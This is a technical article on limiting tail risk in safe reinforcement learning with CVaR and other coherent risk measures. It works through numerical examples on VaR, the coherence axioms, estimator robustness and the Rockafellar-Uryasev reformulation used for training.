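# Constraining the Tail Risk of a Policy: CVaR and Other Coherent Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning

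## What it means to constrain the tail of a policy's cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which goes up when the agent does something its designer wants to limit, such as hitting an obstacle or driving too fast. In most work the designer limits the average cost over many runs. A tail-risk constraint limits the cost of the worst runs. The agent may earn as much reward as it can, as long as the average cost of its worst 5% of runs (or 1%, or 10%) does not exceed a fixed limit. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

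### Policies, episodes and the usual constraint

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier in the history affects those probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s.

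One run from a starting state to the end of the task, or to a time limit, is an episode. The same policy will usually produce a different episode each time, because the starting state, the policy's own choices and the environment's responses can all vary by chance. The total reward R of an episode is therefore a random quantity, and so is its total cost, the cost return:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

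Here cₜ is the cost at step t, and with γ = 1 the cost return is the plain sum.

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost function and a cost limit ℓ. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. The usual problem is to maximise the expected reward E[R] while keeping the expected cost E[C] at or below ℓ. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. In the benchmark's running tasks, the robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds a speed threshold. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the limit on the total cost is 25.

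Many training methods turn the limit into a price. They introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, and work with

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − ℓ).

For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ by adding a small step size times (E[C] − ℓ). With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.15 if the current policy's average cost is 40, then falls by 0.05 if the next policy's is 20. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, a high λ at the end of training means that the agent sacrifices a lot of reward to reduce cost. Under certain conditions, the best policy for the right λ also solves the constrained problem, though it may need to choose between actions at random to meet the limit exactly. This is not guaranteed with neural networks, and Tetteh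 and Fleming note that the method may then fail to meet even the limit on the mean.

Improving the policy requires a direction in which to move its parameters θ, which may be the weights of a neural network. Policy-gradient methods get that direction from sampled episodes. Write W = R − λC for the penalised total of an episode τ, and P(τ) for the probability of that episode under the current policy. Then

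∇E[W] = E[W · ∇ log P(τ)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The factor ∇ log P(τ) is the score of the episode, the direction that makes that episode more likely. The identity follows from ∇P = P ∇ log P. It is useful because P(τ) is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain θ, so the score is just the sum of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) over the steps. The agent can compute it without any model of the environment.

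In practice, one runs N episodes, multiplies each score by its W, and averages the products. The first algorithm for tail constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) works this way. At each iteration, it generates N episodes under the current policy and uses them to update both the policy and the multiplier.

### Two policies with the same average

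In the scheme above, λ changes only in response to the gap between the average cost and the limit. Two policies with the same average cost produce the same gap, no matter how differently their costs are spread over episodes.

Policy A costs 10 in every episode. Policy B costs 0 with probability 0.90, 50 with probability 0.08 and 300 with probability 0.02. The mean cost of B is 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 300 = 10, the same as A's. Both policies satisfy a limit of 25 on the mean cost, although one episode in fifty under B costs twelve times the limit.

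Trained agents can look like Policy B. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard mean-constraining algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. They ran each final policy for 100 fresh episodes and averaged the cost of the ten most costly, which came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. Only CPO (constrained policy optimisation) on the easiest task kept its mean cost within the limit, at 19, and its worst-10% average was 139. Those policies also earned a return of only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25. Every other entry had a mean cost between 47 and 87, so its large tail reflects failed training as much as the gap between mean and tail. Each figure comes from only one to four training runs, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but none of the policies brought its tail within the limit.

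### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Let ε be the tail fraction, the share of worst episodes that matters, such as 0.05. The value-at-risk (VaR) of the cost return is the smallest cost level that C exceeds with probability at most ε:

VaR(C) = the smallest c such that P(C > c) ≤ ε.

For Policy B at ε = 0.05, the VaR is 50, because the cost exceeds 50 with probability 0.02 but exceeds any level from 0 up to but not including 50 with probability 0.10, which is more than ε. Requiring VaR(C) ≤ ℓ is the same as requiring that C exceed ℓ with probability at most ε, which engineers call a chance constraint.

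CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. When the cost return has a continuous distribution, these are the episodes whose cost exceeds the VaR. That cutoff can fail when the distribution is not continuous, as with policy B, where 8% of episodes cost exactly 50 (a probability atom). Only 2% of episodes cost more than 50, which is too few for a 5% tail, and 10% cost 50 or more, which is too many. The tail therefore includes only part of the atom.

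Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, resolve this by splitting the atom. All of the 300s go into the tail, and then just enough of the 50s to bring the total to 5%. In symbols, for a cost with separate possible values,

CVaR(C) = (1/ε) × [ Σ c·P(C = c) over all c above VaR + (ε − P(C > VaR)) × VaR ].

For Policy B that is (0.02 × 300 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 7.5 / 0.05 = 150. Haugh's lecture slides, *Risk Measures*, present the same quantity as the average of the VaRs at all stricter levels, which needs no special rule for atoms. Policy B's VaR is 300 at tail fractions below 0.02 and 50 from 0.02 to 0.05, so the average over the whole range is again 150.

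The two shortcuts that do not split the atom give quite different numbers. The mean cost of episodes at or above the VaR, the "lower" CVaR, is 10 / 0.10 = 100. The mean cost of episodes strictly above it, the "upper" CVaR, is 300. Both can also jump when ε changes slightly. If ε moves from 0.099 to 0.10, the VaR of Policy B drops from 50 to 0, the lower CVaR falls from 100 to 10, and the upper CVaR falls from 300 to 100. CVaR only moves from 100.5 to 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is continuous in ε for any cost distribution with a finite mean.

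Atoms are common in reinforcement learning. If the cost counts steps in violation, the undiscounted cost return is a whole number, and many episodes may share the value 0. Even when the cost is continuous, its empirical distribution from a finite sample is discrete. With 50 episodes and ε = 0.05, the tail contains 2.5 episodes, so the CVaR estimate adds the two highest costs to half of the third highest and divides by 2.5. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, do the same calculation for six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12. The two largest losses each get a weight of 2/5, and the third largest gets 1/5.

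Raising the cost of Policy B's rare episodes from 300 to 30,000 gives a third policy. The table shows all three at ε = 0.05.

| Policy | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: 0, 50 or 300 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| B with 30,000 in place of 300 | 604 | 50 | 12,030 |

The VaR stays at 50 because the probability of exceeding 50 is still 0.02. A chance constraint with a limit of 60 would therefore accept both the original policy and the altered one. CVaR rises to (0.02 × 30,000 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 12,030. The mean also rises, to 604, so an ordinary constraint on the average would catch this change, but the mean cannot distinguish A from the original B.

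CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, meaning that it obeys four consistency rules, one of which VaR breaks. It is practical to train on because it is the minimum of a simple function over one extra variable. These two properties account for much of its use.

### Converting between conventions

CVaR comes from finance. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) developed it for choosing portfolios and noted that the method would also work elsewhere. Operations researchers then applied it to Markov decision processes, in papers from 2006 to 2011 that Chow and colleagues list. In the following years, reinforcement-learning researchers used it for problems too large to solve exactly.

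Notation differs between fields, and two differences cause most of the confusion. Some authors measure a cost or loss, where large values are bad, and others a reward or profit, where small values are bad. For the worst 5% of outcomes, some state the level as 0.05, the size of the tail, and others as 0.95, the confidence level.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, differ from the 2002 definition on both counts. Their X is a profit and their α is a tail fraction, and they define

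ES(X) = −(1/α) × [ E[X; X ≤ q] + q(α − P(X ≤ q)) ],

where q is the lower α-quantile of X, the smallest value that X stays at or below with probability at least α, and E[X; X ≤ q] counts X only where it is at most q. To convert, set X = −C and α = ε. Policy B then pays 0, −50 or −300, and its 0.05-quantile is −50. The first term is 0.08 × (−50) + 0.02 × (−300) = −10. The second is −50 × (0.05 − 0.10) = +2.5, and it does the work of splitting the atom. The sum is −7.5, and dividing by 0.05 and changing the sign gives 150, as before. In the profit convention a limit of ℓ on this risk becomes a floor: the average profit over the worst 5% of episodes must be at least −ℓ.

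Getting the level wrong is worse than getting the sign wrong, because the result still looks plausible. A reader who takes 0.95 to be the tail fraction averages over the worst 95% of Policy B's episodes and gets 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5. That is barely above the mean and would satisfy a limit of 25, but the true value is 150, six times that limit.

Recent papers on safe reinforcement learning use both conventions, sometimes under the same name. Tetteh and Fleming write CVaR with α = 0.1 for the worst 10%. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), the subscript α refers to the worst 1 − α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) calls ε the "confidence level" but uses it for the tail fraction. It also equates the mean cost at or above the VaR with the average of the top quantiles. This is true for continuous costs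 but not for Policy B, where the two values are 100 and 150. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses α for the tail fraction when defining CVaR and for the confidence level two equations later.

Older and more careful works have the same problem. Chow and colleagues divide by 1 − α, so their α is a confidence level, yet they describe the result as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction of losses". In their CVaR constraint, α is the confidence level and β is the cost limit, but in their chance constraint, α is the cost limit and β is the permitted probability.

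The formula shows what "level" means more reliably than the surrounding text does. If the formula divides by the level, the level is the tail fraction ε; if it divides by one minus the level, the level is the confidence level 1 − ε. Policy B is a quick test of an implementation. With a 5% tail, a correct implementation returns 150, and a result of 100, 300 or 10.5 shows which mistake was made.

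## Choosing a risk measure: the coherence axioms and the case against value-at-risk

VaR and CVaR are two of many rules that turn the distribution of the cost return into a single number, which the designer can compare with a limit. Others include the mean, the worst possible cost, and the mean plus a multiple of the variance. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that any sensible rule should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all of them. The paper is about financial risk, but the properties make sense for the cost of a policy too.

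### The four axioms

Write ρ(C) for the risk of a cost return C, so that the constraint on the policy is ρ(C) ≤ ℓ. The axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then ρ(C) ≤ ρ(C′).
- Translation-equivariance: ρ(C + a) = ρ(C) + a for any fixed number a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(bC) = bρ(C) for any b ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(C + C′) ≤ ρ(C) + ρ(C′).

If a risk measure violates monotonicity, a designer who uses it can reject a policy and accept one that is never better. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example for the mean plus the variance. Under four equally likely disturbances, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first controller but 3.4375 for the second, whose costs vary less. A limit of 3.5 would therefore exclude the better controller, and an agent could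 meet the limit by doing worse in its best episodes.

Under translation-equivariance, a fixed cost uses up exactly its own amount of the limit. If every episode starts with an unavoidable cost of 10, a limit of 25 on the total is the same as a limit of 15 on the rest. Variance on its own violates this axiom. A policy that costs 1,000 in every episode has a variance of 0, so a limit on variance would allow it.

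Positive homogeneity means that the choice of units does not matter. Mean plus variance lacks this property. If a policy's cost has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, its risk is 2, which is within a limit of 3. In units a tenth of the size, the mean becomes 10, the variance 100 and the limit 30, so the same policy fails with a risk of 110.

Subadditivity lets a designer divide a risk limit among the parts of a total cost. If a robot's collisions have a risk of at most 15 and its speeding a risk of at most 10, the two together have a risk of at most 25. Haugh notes that this property allows a firm to decentralise its risk management. Without it, each part can stay within its limit while the total exceeds the overall limit. Some papers, including *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015), list convexity instead of subadditivity. Convexity means that the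 risk of a weighted average of two costs is at most the weighted average of their risks. For measures that satisfy positive homogeneity, the two conditions are equivalent.

### How VaR breaks subadditivity

VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Consider a robot with two independent subsystems, each of which fails in 4% of episodes at a cost of 100. The cost of one subsystem exceeds 0 with probability 0.04, which is less than ε = 0.05, so its VaR is 0. At least one of the two fails with probability 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is more than ε, so the VaR of the combined cost is 100. This violates subadditivity because the combined VaR is greater than the sum of the separate VaRs, which is 0.

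The CVaR of one subsystem is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, both fail with probability 0.0016 and exactly one fails with probability 0.0768. The worst 5% of episodes consists of all the double failures and enough single failures to make up the rest:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2.

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160, consistent with subadditivity. The comparison gets stranger if a shared fault, such as a loss of power, makes the subsystems always fail together.

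| | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem | 0 | 80 |
| Both, failing independently | 100 | 103.2 |
| Both, always failing together | 0 | 160 |

With a shared fault, 4% of episodes have a cost of 200, and the VaR of the pair drops back to 0. A designer who compared the two robots by VaR would pick the one with the shared fault, even though it is clearly worse by CVaR.

Haugh gives a larger version with 100 independent bonds, each of which loses 100 with probability 0.02 and otherwise gains 5. The 95% VaR of putting everything into one bond is −500, meaning a gain of 500, because a single bond defaults less than 5% of the time. The VaR of spreading the money equally over all 100 bonds is a loss of 25. CVaR reverses this ranking, since it is 3,700 for the single bond and about 68 for the diversified portfolio.

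CVaR is coherent only if its definition correctly splits any probability mass concentrated at the VaR. Acerbi and Tasche point out that some definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous losses but lose coherence when the distribution has jumps. One of these is the "lower" CVaR, the mean cost of episodes at or above the VaR. For one subsystem the VaR is 0, so the lower CVaR averages over all episodes and is 4. For the independent pair it is 8 / 0.0784, or about 102, far more than the two subsystems' sum of 4 + 4.

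The other complaint about VaR is that it does not depend on how bad the tail is. The VaR of Policy B stayed at 50 when its rare cost rose from 300 to 30,000. Majumdar and Pavone show that minimising VaR can even favour a controller with a far worse tail. In their example, two controllers each have three possible costs, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first controller's costs are 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 1, 1.99 and ten billion. At a tail fraction of 0.3, the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second controller.

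### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted episodes

Every coherent measure can take the same form, which explains why subadditivity holds. Tamar and colleagues state the theorem for a finite set of outcomes. A risk measure is coherent if and only if there is a convex, closed and bounded set U of probability distributions such that

ρ(C) = max over Q in U of E_Q[C].

The risk is the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set U, called the risk envelope. Each coherent measure has its own envelope.

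Every measure of this form is coherent. For any single distribution Q, the expected cost satisfies all four axioms, with equality in subadditivity. Taking the maximum preserves monotonicity, translation-equivariance and positive homogeneity. Subadditivity also holds. The risk of a sum of two costs cannot exceed the sum of their risks, because the sum is evaluated under one distribution, while each cost on its own is evaluated under the distribution that is worst for it. The harder half of the theorem is the converse, that every coherent measure has this form.

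For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution Q in which no outcome is more than 1/ε times as likely as under the true distribution P:

Q(ω) / P(ω) ≤ 1/ε for every outcome ω.

At ε = 0.05, an imagined adversary may make any outcome up to 20 times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. For one subsystem, the adversary can raise the failure probability from 0.04 to 0.80, which gives an expected cost of 80. For the independent pair, the adversary first raises the probability of a double failure from 0.0016 to the cap of 0.032, then assigns the remaining 0.968 to single failures. The expected cost is 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2, which matches the earlier figure for the pair. Each subsystem now fails with probability 0.516. The adversary cannot raise both to 0.80, because that would require a double failure at least 60% of the time.

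At ε = 1 the cap is 1, so the envelope contains only P and CVaR is the mean. When ε is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, the envelope includes the distribution that puts all its weight on that outcome, so CVaR is the worst-case cost. The dual form also shows that CVaR protects against limited errors in the probabilities, which matters when a policy faces conditions that differ from training.

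### Whether realistic costs break subadditivity

The best-developed defence of VaR is that it can fail subadditivity but rarely does. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) study losses with fat tails, where the probability of a loss greater than x shrinks roughly like x to the power −k. A smaller k, called the tail index, means a fatter tail. They prove that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail whenever k is greater than 1, even if the two losses depend on each other. Most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5. In 10,000 simulated samples of 1,000 observations each, two independent returns with an index of 3 never violated subadditivity at the 1% or 5% level. With a correlation of 0.5, violations occurred in 1.7% of samples at the 1% level and 0.1% at the 5% level. When the index was 1, so that the mean no longer existed, violations occurred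 in over 40% of samples.

In *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (2012), the journal version of that work, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues add that banks and regulators have practical reasons to like VaR, which needs less data than expected shortfall and is easier to test against later outcomes. They also found that VaR estimated directly from a small sample can violate subadditivity even where VaR is subadditive in theory, because the estimate depends on only a handful of observations. Fitting a power law to the tail removed most of these violations.

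I expect this defence to hold for many portfolios, but it transfers badly to safety costs. The 2005 paper makes an exception for assets that hardly move most of the time and then jump, such as a pegged currency or a bond that pays steadily until it defaults. Daníelsson and colleagues write that violations in those cases are likely to be "a matter of serious concern". They simulated returns with a 0.5% chance of a loss of about 10 on top of ordinary noise. At the 1% level, subadditivity failed in 25% of the samples of 1,000 observations and in 43.8% of the samples of a million. It never failed at the 5% level. A robot that usually incurs no cost and occasionally crashes is much closer to the defaulting bond than to a share in Microsoft.

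For the two subsystems, VaR violates subadditivity only if ε is at least 0.04 and below 0.0784. At ε = 0.01, each subsystem has a VaR of 100, and so does the pair, so subadditivity holds. Choosing a small ε doesn't rule out the violation, however, because training changes the failure probability. If avoiding failures reduces reward, an agent under a VaR constraint can earn more reward by letting each subsystem fail almost as often as ε allows, and the violation occurs at those failure probabilities.

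Another objection is that subadditivity is undesirable even in principle. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* argues that if regulators set insurers' capital requirements with a subadditive rule, two insurers that merge may hold less capital than they did apart, which can raise the risk of a shortfall. The paper proposes an additional condition, which VaR satisfies at a suitable confidence level. The worry is reasonable for capital rules, but in reinforcement learning the designer fixes the cost limit ℓ, which does not shrink when two sources of cost are added together.

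### Outliers

A drawback of CVaR's sensitivity to extreme costs is that one unusual observation can change its estimate substantially. With 100 episodes and ε = 0.05, every 1,000 added to the cost of the worst episode raises the CVaR estimate by 200 without changing the VaR estimate.

Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo made this a general objection in 2010. According to *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016), they found that the usual way of estimating a risk measure, applying it to the observed sample, is robust for VaR but not for expected shortfall or any other measure with the convexity property. An estimate that isn't robust can change sharply from day to day, which makes it hard to use and even harder to check. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) traces the problem to subadditivity, which forces a measure to depend on extreme events.

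Their notion of robustness is demanding, though. Roughly, it requires that moving a tiny amount of probability never changes the result much, however far that probability moves. According to *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013), the ordinary mean also fails this requirement, so the objection would count against the standard constraint on average cost too. VaR passes only where the quantile does not jump at the chosen level. If a subsystem's failure probability rises from 0.049 to 0.051, its VaR at ε = 0.05 jumps from 0 to 100, while its CVaR rises from 98 to 100. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical notion is unsuitable for measuring risk, and replace it with an index that trades off robustness against sensitivity to the tail.

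An outlier in financial data may be an error, but in a simulator it is usually a real episode in which the policy incurred a very high cost, and the constraint is meant to catch such episodes. Benchmarks also tend to cap the cost of an episode. In the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, for example, it cannot exceed 1,000.

Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, weaken the objection. They agree that the usual estimate is fragile, but construct another that stays accurate even if someone maliciously alters a small share of the data. The fragility therefore comes from the usual way of estimating expected shortfall, not from expected shortfall itself. It is unclear whether such an estimator would work inside a training loop, where the data change as the policy does.

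Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study what happens when someone optimises a risk measure using a slightly wrong distribution. For many simple problems, they find that solutions based on expected shortfall are generally robust, while those based on VaR generally are not. I think this is the more relevant test for reinforcement learning, because the agent is an optimiser. An agent that takes as much risk as VaR allows has a failure probability just below ε, where a small error in the distribution can move the VaR from 0 to 100.

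### Elicitability

A statistic is elicitable if reporting its true value gives the best expected score under some scoring rule. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and VaR through a score that penalises over- and underestimates by different amounts. Elicitability matters for comparing forecasts and for training, since a neural network learns to predict a quantity by minimising such a score. In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that expected shortfall is not elicitable.

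A small example shows why. One policy costs 80 in every episode. Another costs 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. Both have a CVaR of 80 at ε = 0.05. If a scoring rule worked for CVaR, 80 would get the best expected score under either policy, and so it would also get the best expected score if a coin toss decided which policy to run. But the CVaR of the coin toss is not 80. It costs 100 with probability 0.02 and 80 with probability 0.50, so its CVaR is

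(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 88.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel supplied most of the answer in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2016), which proved that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, so a forecaster who reports both can be scored properly. Reporting both takes little extra work, since methods that estimate CVaR nearly always compute the VaR along the way. One can also check a trained policy without a scoring rule, by running it for many fresh episodes and comparing its CVaR with the limit. Regulators seem to have been satisfied too. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

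The coin toss is more troubling still because choosing at random between two policies can break a CVaR limit of 80 that each policy meets on its own. Coherence does not prevent this, because subadditivity is about adding costs, not mixing policies. In finance, where an investor combines assets, coherence has a large computational benefit. Daníelsson and colleagues note that expected shortfall enters a portfolio problem as a linear constraint, while VaR makes the problem NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known. This benefit does not simply carry over to reinforcement learning, because a policy changes the probabilities of episodes instead of the cost of each one. Tamar and colleagues say that techniques for the portfolio case are unsuitable for most reinforcement learning.

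### Large costs that are worse than proportional

Under positive homogeneity, a loss ten times as large is exactly ten times as risky. Critics object that the risk of very large positions may grow faster than their size, for instance because they are hard to sell. Haugh points out that a subadditive measure cannot capture this. Subadditivity implies that n copies of the same loss have at most n times its risk. Those who want risk to grow faster than size usually drop both axioms and keep convexity, which gives the larger class of convex risk measures.

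For a safety constraint, a simpler remedy is to put the severity of each outcome in the cost function. If a crash at high speed is a hundred times worse than one at low speed, it should have a hundred times the cost, and the risk measure can then treat the units as neutral. This relies heavily on the cost function being right. Majumdar and Pavone warn that shaping costs to produce cautious behaviour easily becomes "cost function hacking" and may lead to irrational choices. They propose expressing costs in money, which at least gives the numbers a meaning outside the cost function.

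### Coherence for robots, and when VaR is enough

Majumdar and Pavone make the case for coherent measures in robotics by imagining a Robot Certification Agency that requires owners to deposit enough money to cover a robot's possible costs before anyone may operate it. The risk is the size of the deposit. An agency that used the mean would approve a car that sometimes crashes if its average cost were acceptable, and one that used the worst case would never allow the car to be driven. Majumdar and Pavone require the four axioms above and two more, which are that the risks of two costs that always rise and fall together add up exactly, and that risk depends only on the distribution of the cost. The measures that satisfy all six are the spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels and include CVaR itself, the mean and the worst case.

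The argument depends on the deposit being a good model of safety, and for some tasks it is not. Majumdar and Pavone themselves have doubts about subadditivity. Suppose a humanoid robot's cost has one term for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot stay upright and watch its target as separate tasks, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare their combined risk with the risk of each alone.

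Subadditivity is still useful in such a case, because the cost return is a sum over time. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of a collision at every step, independently, and each collision costs 1. The VaR at ε = 0.05 is 0 for every single step. Over 1,000 steps, however, the robot has a 63% chance of at least one collision, and the VaR of the total is 3. Checking VaR step by step would therefore miss the episode's risk. The CVaR of each step is 0.02, so by subadditivity the CVaR of the whole episode is at most 20. The true value is about 3.5, so the bound is valid but loose.

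A VaR constraint is the right choice when failure is all or nothing and every failure is equally bad. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as hitting an obstacle. If failure has cost 100 and probability p ≤ ε, and success has cost 0, the CVaR at level ε is 100p/ε. Requiring a CVaR of at most 80 at ε = 0.05 is then equivalent to requiring p ≤ 0.04, which is clearer to state directly.

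Which robot is better depends on what counts as a failure. If one failure already ends the mission and a second adds no further harm, the robot with the shared fault is better because it loses 4% of its missions instead of 7.84%. The cost should then be 100 whether one or both subsystems fail, and with that cost VaR and CVaR both favour the shared fault. But if a double failure can injure someone and a single one cannot, the cost must distinguish between them, and a chance constraint on "any failure" would accept the robot with the shared fault even though it is more dangerous.

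## Rewriting the CVaR constraint so that a policy can be trained on it

The designer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose CVaR is at most ℓ. Defining CVaR as the average over the worst 5% of episodes does not immediately give a way to train such a policy, because which episodes are in the worst 5% can change as training changes the policy.

### A threshold that moves

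Policy B has a cost of 0, 50 or 300 with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so at ε = 0.05 its VaR is 50 and its CVaR is 150. If an update cuts the probability of a cost of 50 from 0.08 to 0.02, only 4% of episodes have a nonzero cost. The VaR then falls to 0, but the CVaR falls only to (0.02 × 300 + 0.02 × 50) / 0.05 = 140.

If the threshold is frozen at 50, an agent trained to lower the average cost of the episodes at or above it could improve its score by behaving worse. For example, if it raised the cost of a tenth of all episodes from 0 to 50, that average would fall from 100 to (0.02 × 300 + 0.18 × 50) / 0.20 = 75, although no episode had improved.

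The direct remedy is to re-estimate the threshold for every new policy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) describes one such algorithm, which simulates episodes under the current policy, estimates the VaR, uses it to estimate the CVaR and its gradient, and then updates the policy and the multiplier. Rockafellar and Uryasev found in 2000 that one can calculate CVaR without first knowing the VaR, by making the threshold a free variable and minimising over it.

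### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Let η be any number, and write (x)+ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then (C − η)+ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds η. Define

F(η) = η + E[(C − η)+] / ε.

The formula states that

CVaR(C) = min over η of F(η).

For Policy B at ε = 0.05:

| η | Average excess E[(C − η)+] | F(η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 200 |
| 50 | 5 | 150 |
| 100 | 4 | 180 |
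| 300 | 0 | 300 |

The lowest value is 150, the CVaR, and it occurs at η = 50, the VaR.

To see why this always works, raise η by a tiny amount δ. The first term of F goes up by δ. In every episode whose cost is above η, the excess goes down by δ, so the second term falls by δ × P(C > η) / ε. The slope of F just to the right of η is therefore

1 − P(C > η) / ε.

Lowering η by δ increases the excess in episodes with C = η as well as those with C > η, so the slope just to the left of η is 1 − P(C ≥ η) / ε. Neither P(C > η) nor P(C ≥ η) can grow as η rises, so the slope of F never falls. F is therefore convex, and any local minimum is a global minimum. For Policy B, the slope is −1 between 0 and 50 and 0.6 between 50 and 300, which explains the values in the table.

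F is at its minimum wherever the left slope is at most 0 and the right slope is at least 0, that is, wherever

P(C > η) ≤ ε ≤ P(C ≥ η).

The smallest η that satisfies this is the VaR by definition. Each episode above the VaR contributes its cost minus the VaR to the average excess, so substituting η = VaR into F and collecting terms gives the atom-splitting formula for CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2000 proof assumed a continuous cost distribution. In 2002 they used the two one-sided slopes to extend it to every distribution with a finite mean, and noted that no such formula holds for the "upper" or "lower" CVaR.

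More than one value of η can minimise F. At ε = 0.02, exactly 2% of Policy B's episodes cost more than 50, so F has slope 0 between η = 50 and η = 300 and equals 300 throughout that range. The CVaR is correct whichever of these values the minimisation returns, but the returned η may not be the VaR.

The same argument applies to a batch of sampled episodes, with shares of the batch in place of probabilities. With 50 episodes and ε = 0.05, F is lowest when η equals the third-highest cost, and this minimum matches the earlier hand calculation for such a batch. With 100 episodes, any η between the fifth- and sixth-highest costs minimizes F.

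F(η) is never below the CVaR, so an inaccurate η can only overstate a policy's risk, as long as the expectation itself is accurate. The minimum value of F also usually changes more smoothly than the η where it occurs, which Rockafellar and Uryasev give as the basic reason why CVaR behaves better than VaR when a decision changes. In the update above, the minimising η jumped from 50 to 0, but the minimum moved only from 150 to 140.

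### From a limit on CVaR to a joint problem

Write the problem with θ for the policy's parameters:

maximise E[R] over θ, subject to CVaR(C) ≤ ℓ.

Replacing CVaR by F gives a problem in which the agent also chooses η:

maximise E[R] over θ and η, subject to η + E[(C − η)+] / ε ≤ ℓ.

Chow and colleagues show that dropping the minimum over η from the constraint, and optimizing over the policy and η jointly, leaves the best reward and the best policies unchanged. If a policy meets the CVaR limit, setting η to its VaR makes F equal to the CVaR, so the pair meets the rewritten constraint with the same reward. The joint problem can therefore do at least as well as the original. Conversely, if a policy and some η together meet the rewritten constraint, the policy's CVaR is at most F(η), which is at most ℓ, so the policy also meets the original limit. The joint problem therefore can't do better than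 the original.

A policy is feasible in the joint problem if at least one η satisfies the rewritten constraint. With a limit of 160, Policy B is feasible because it satisfies the constraint at η = 50, even though it fails at η = 100, where F is 180.

When the limit is not binding, a range of η values can satisfy the rewritten constraint. Policy A's cost is always 10, so its VaR is 10, but with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 25 it satisfies the constraint for every η from about 9.2 to 25. A trained agent's η can therefore safely be taken as its VaR only if something has minimised F over η. In any solution, though, η is at most ℓ, because the average excess cannot be negative.

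Rockafellar and Uryasev prove the same equivalence for several CVaR limits at once. A designer could require an average of at most 25 over the worst 10% of episodes and at most 100 over the worst 1%, with a separate η for each limit.

### The Lagrangian and its three gradients

The rewritten constraint can now take a multiplier λ ≥ 0, as the constraint on the average did:

L(θ, η, λ) = E[R] − λ × ( η + E[(C − η)+] / ε − ℓ ).

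Training adjusts θ and η to increase L, and λ to decrease it. Chow and colleagues minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so their signs are reversed.

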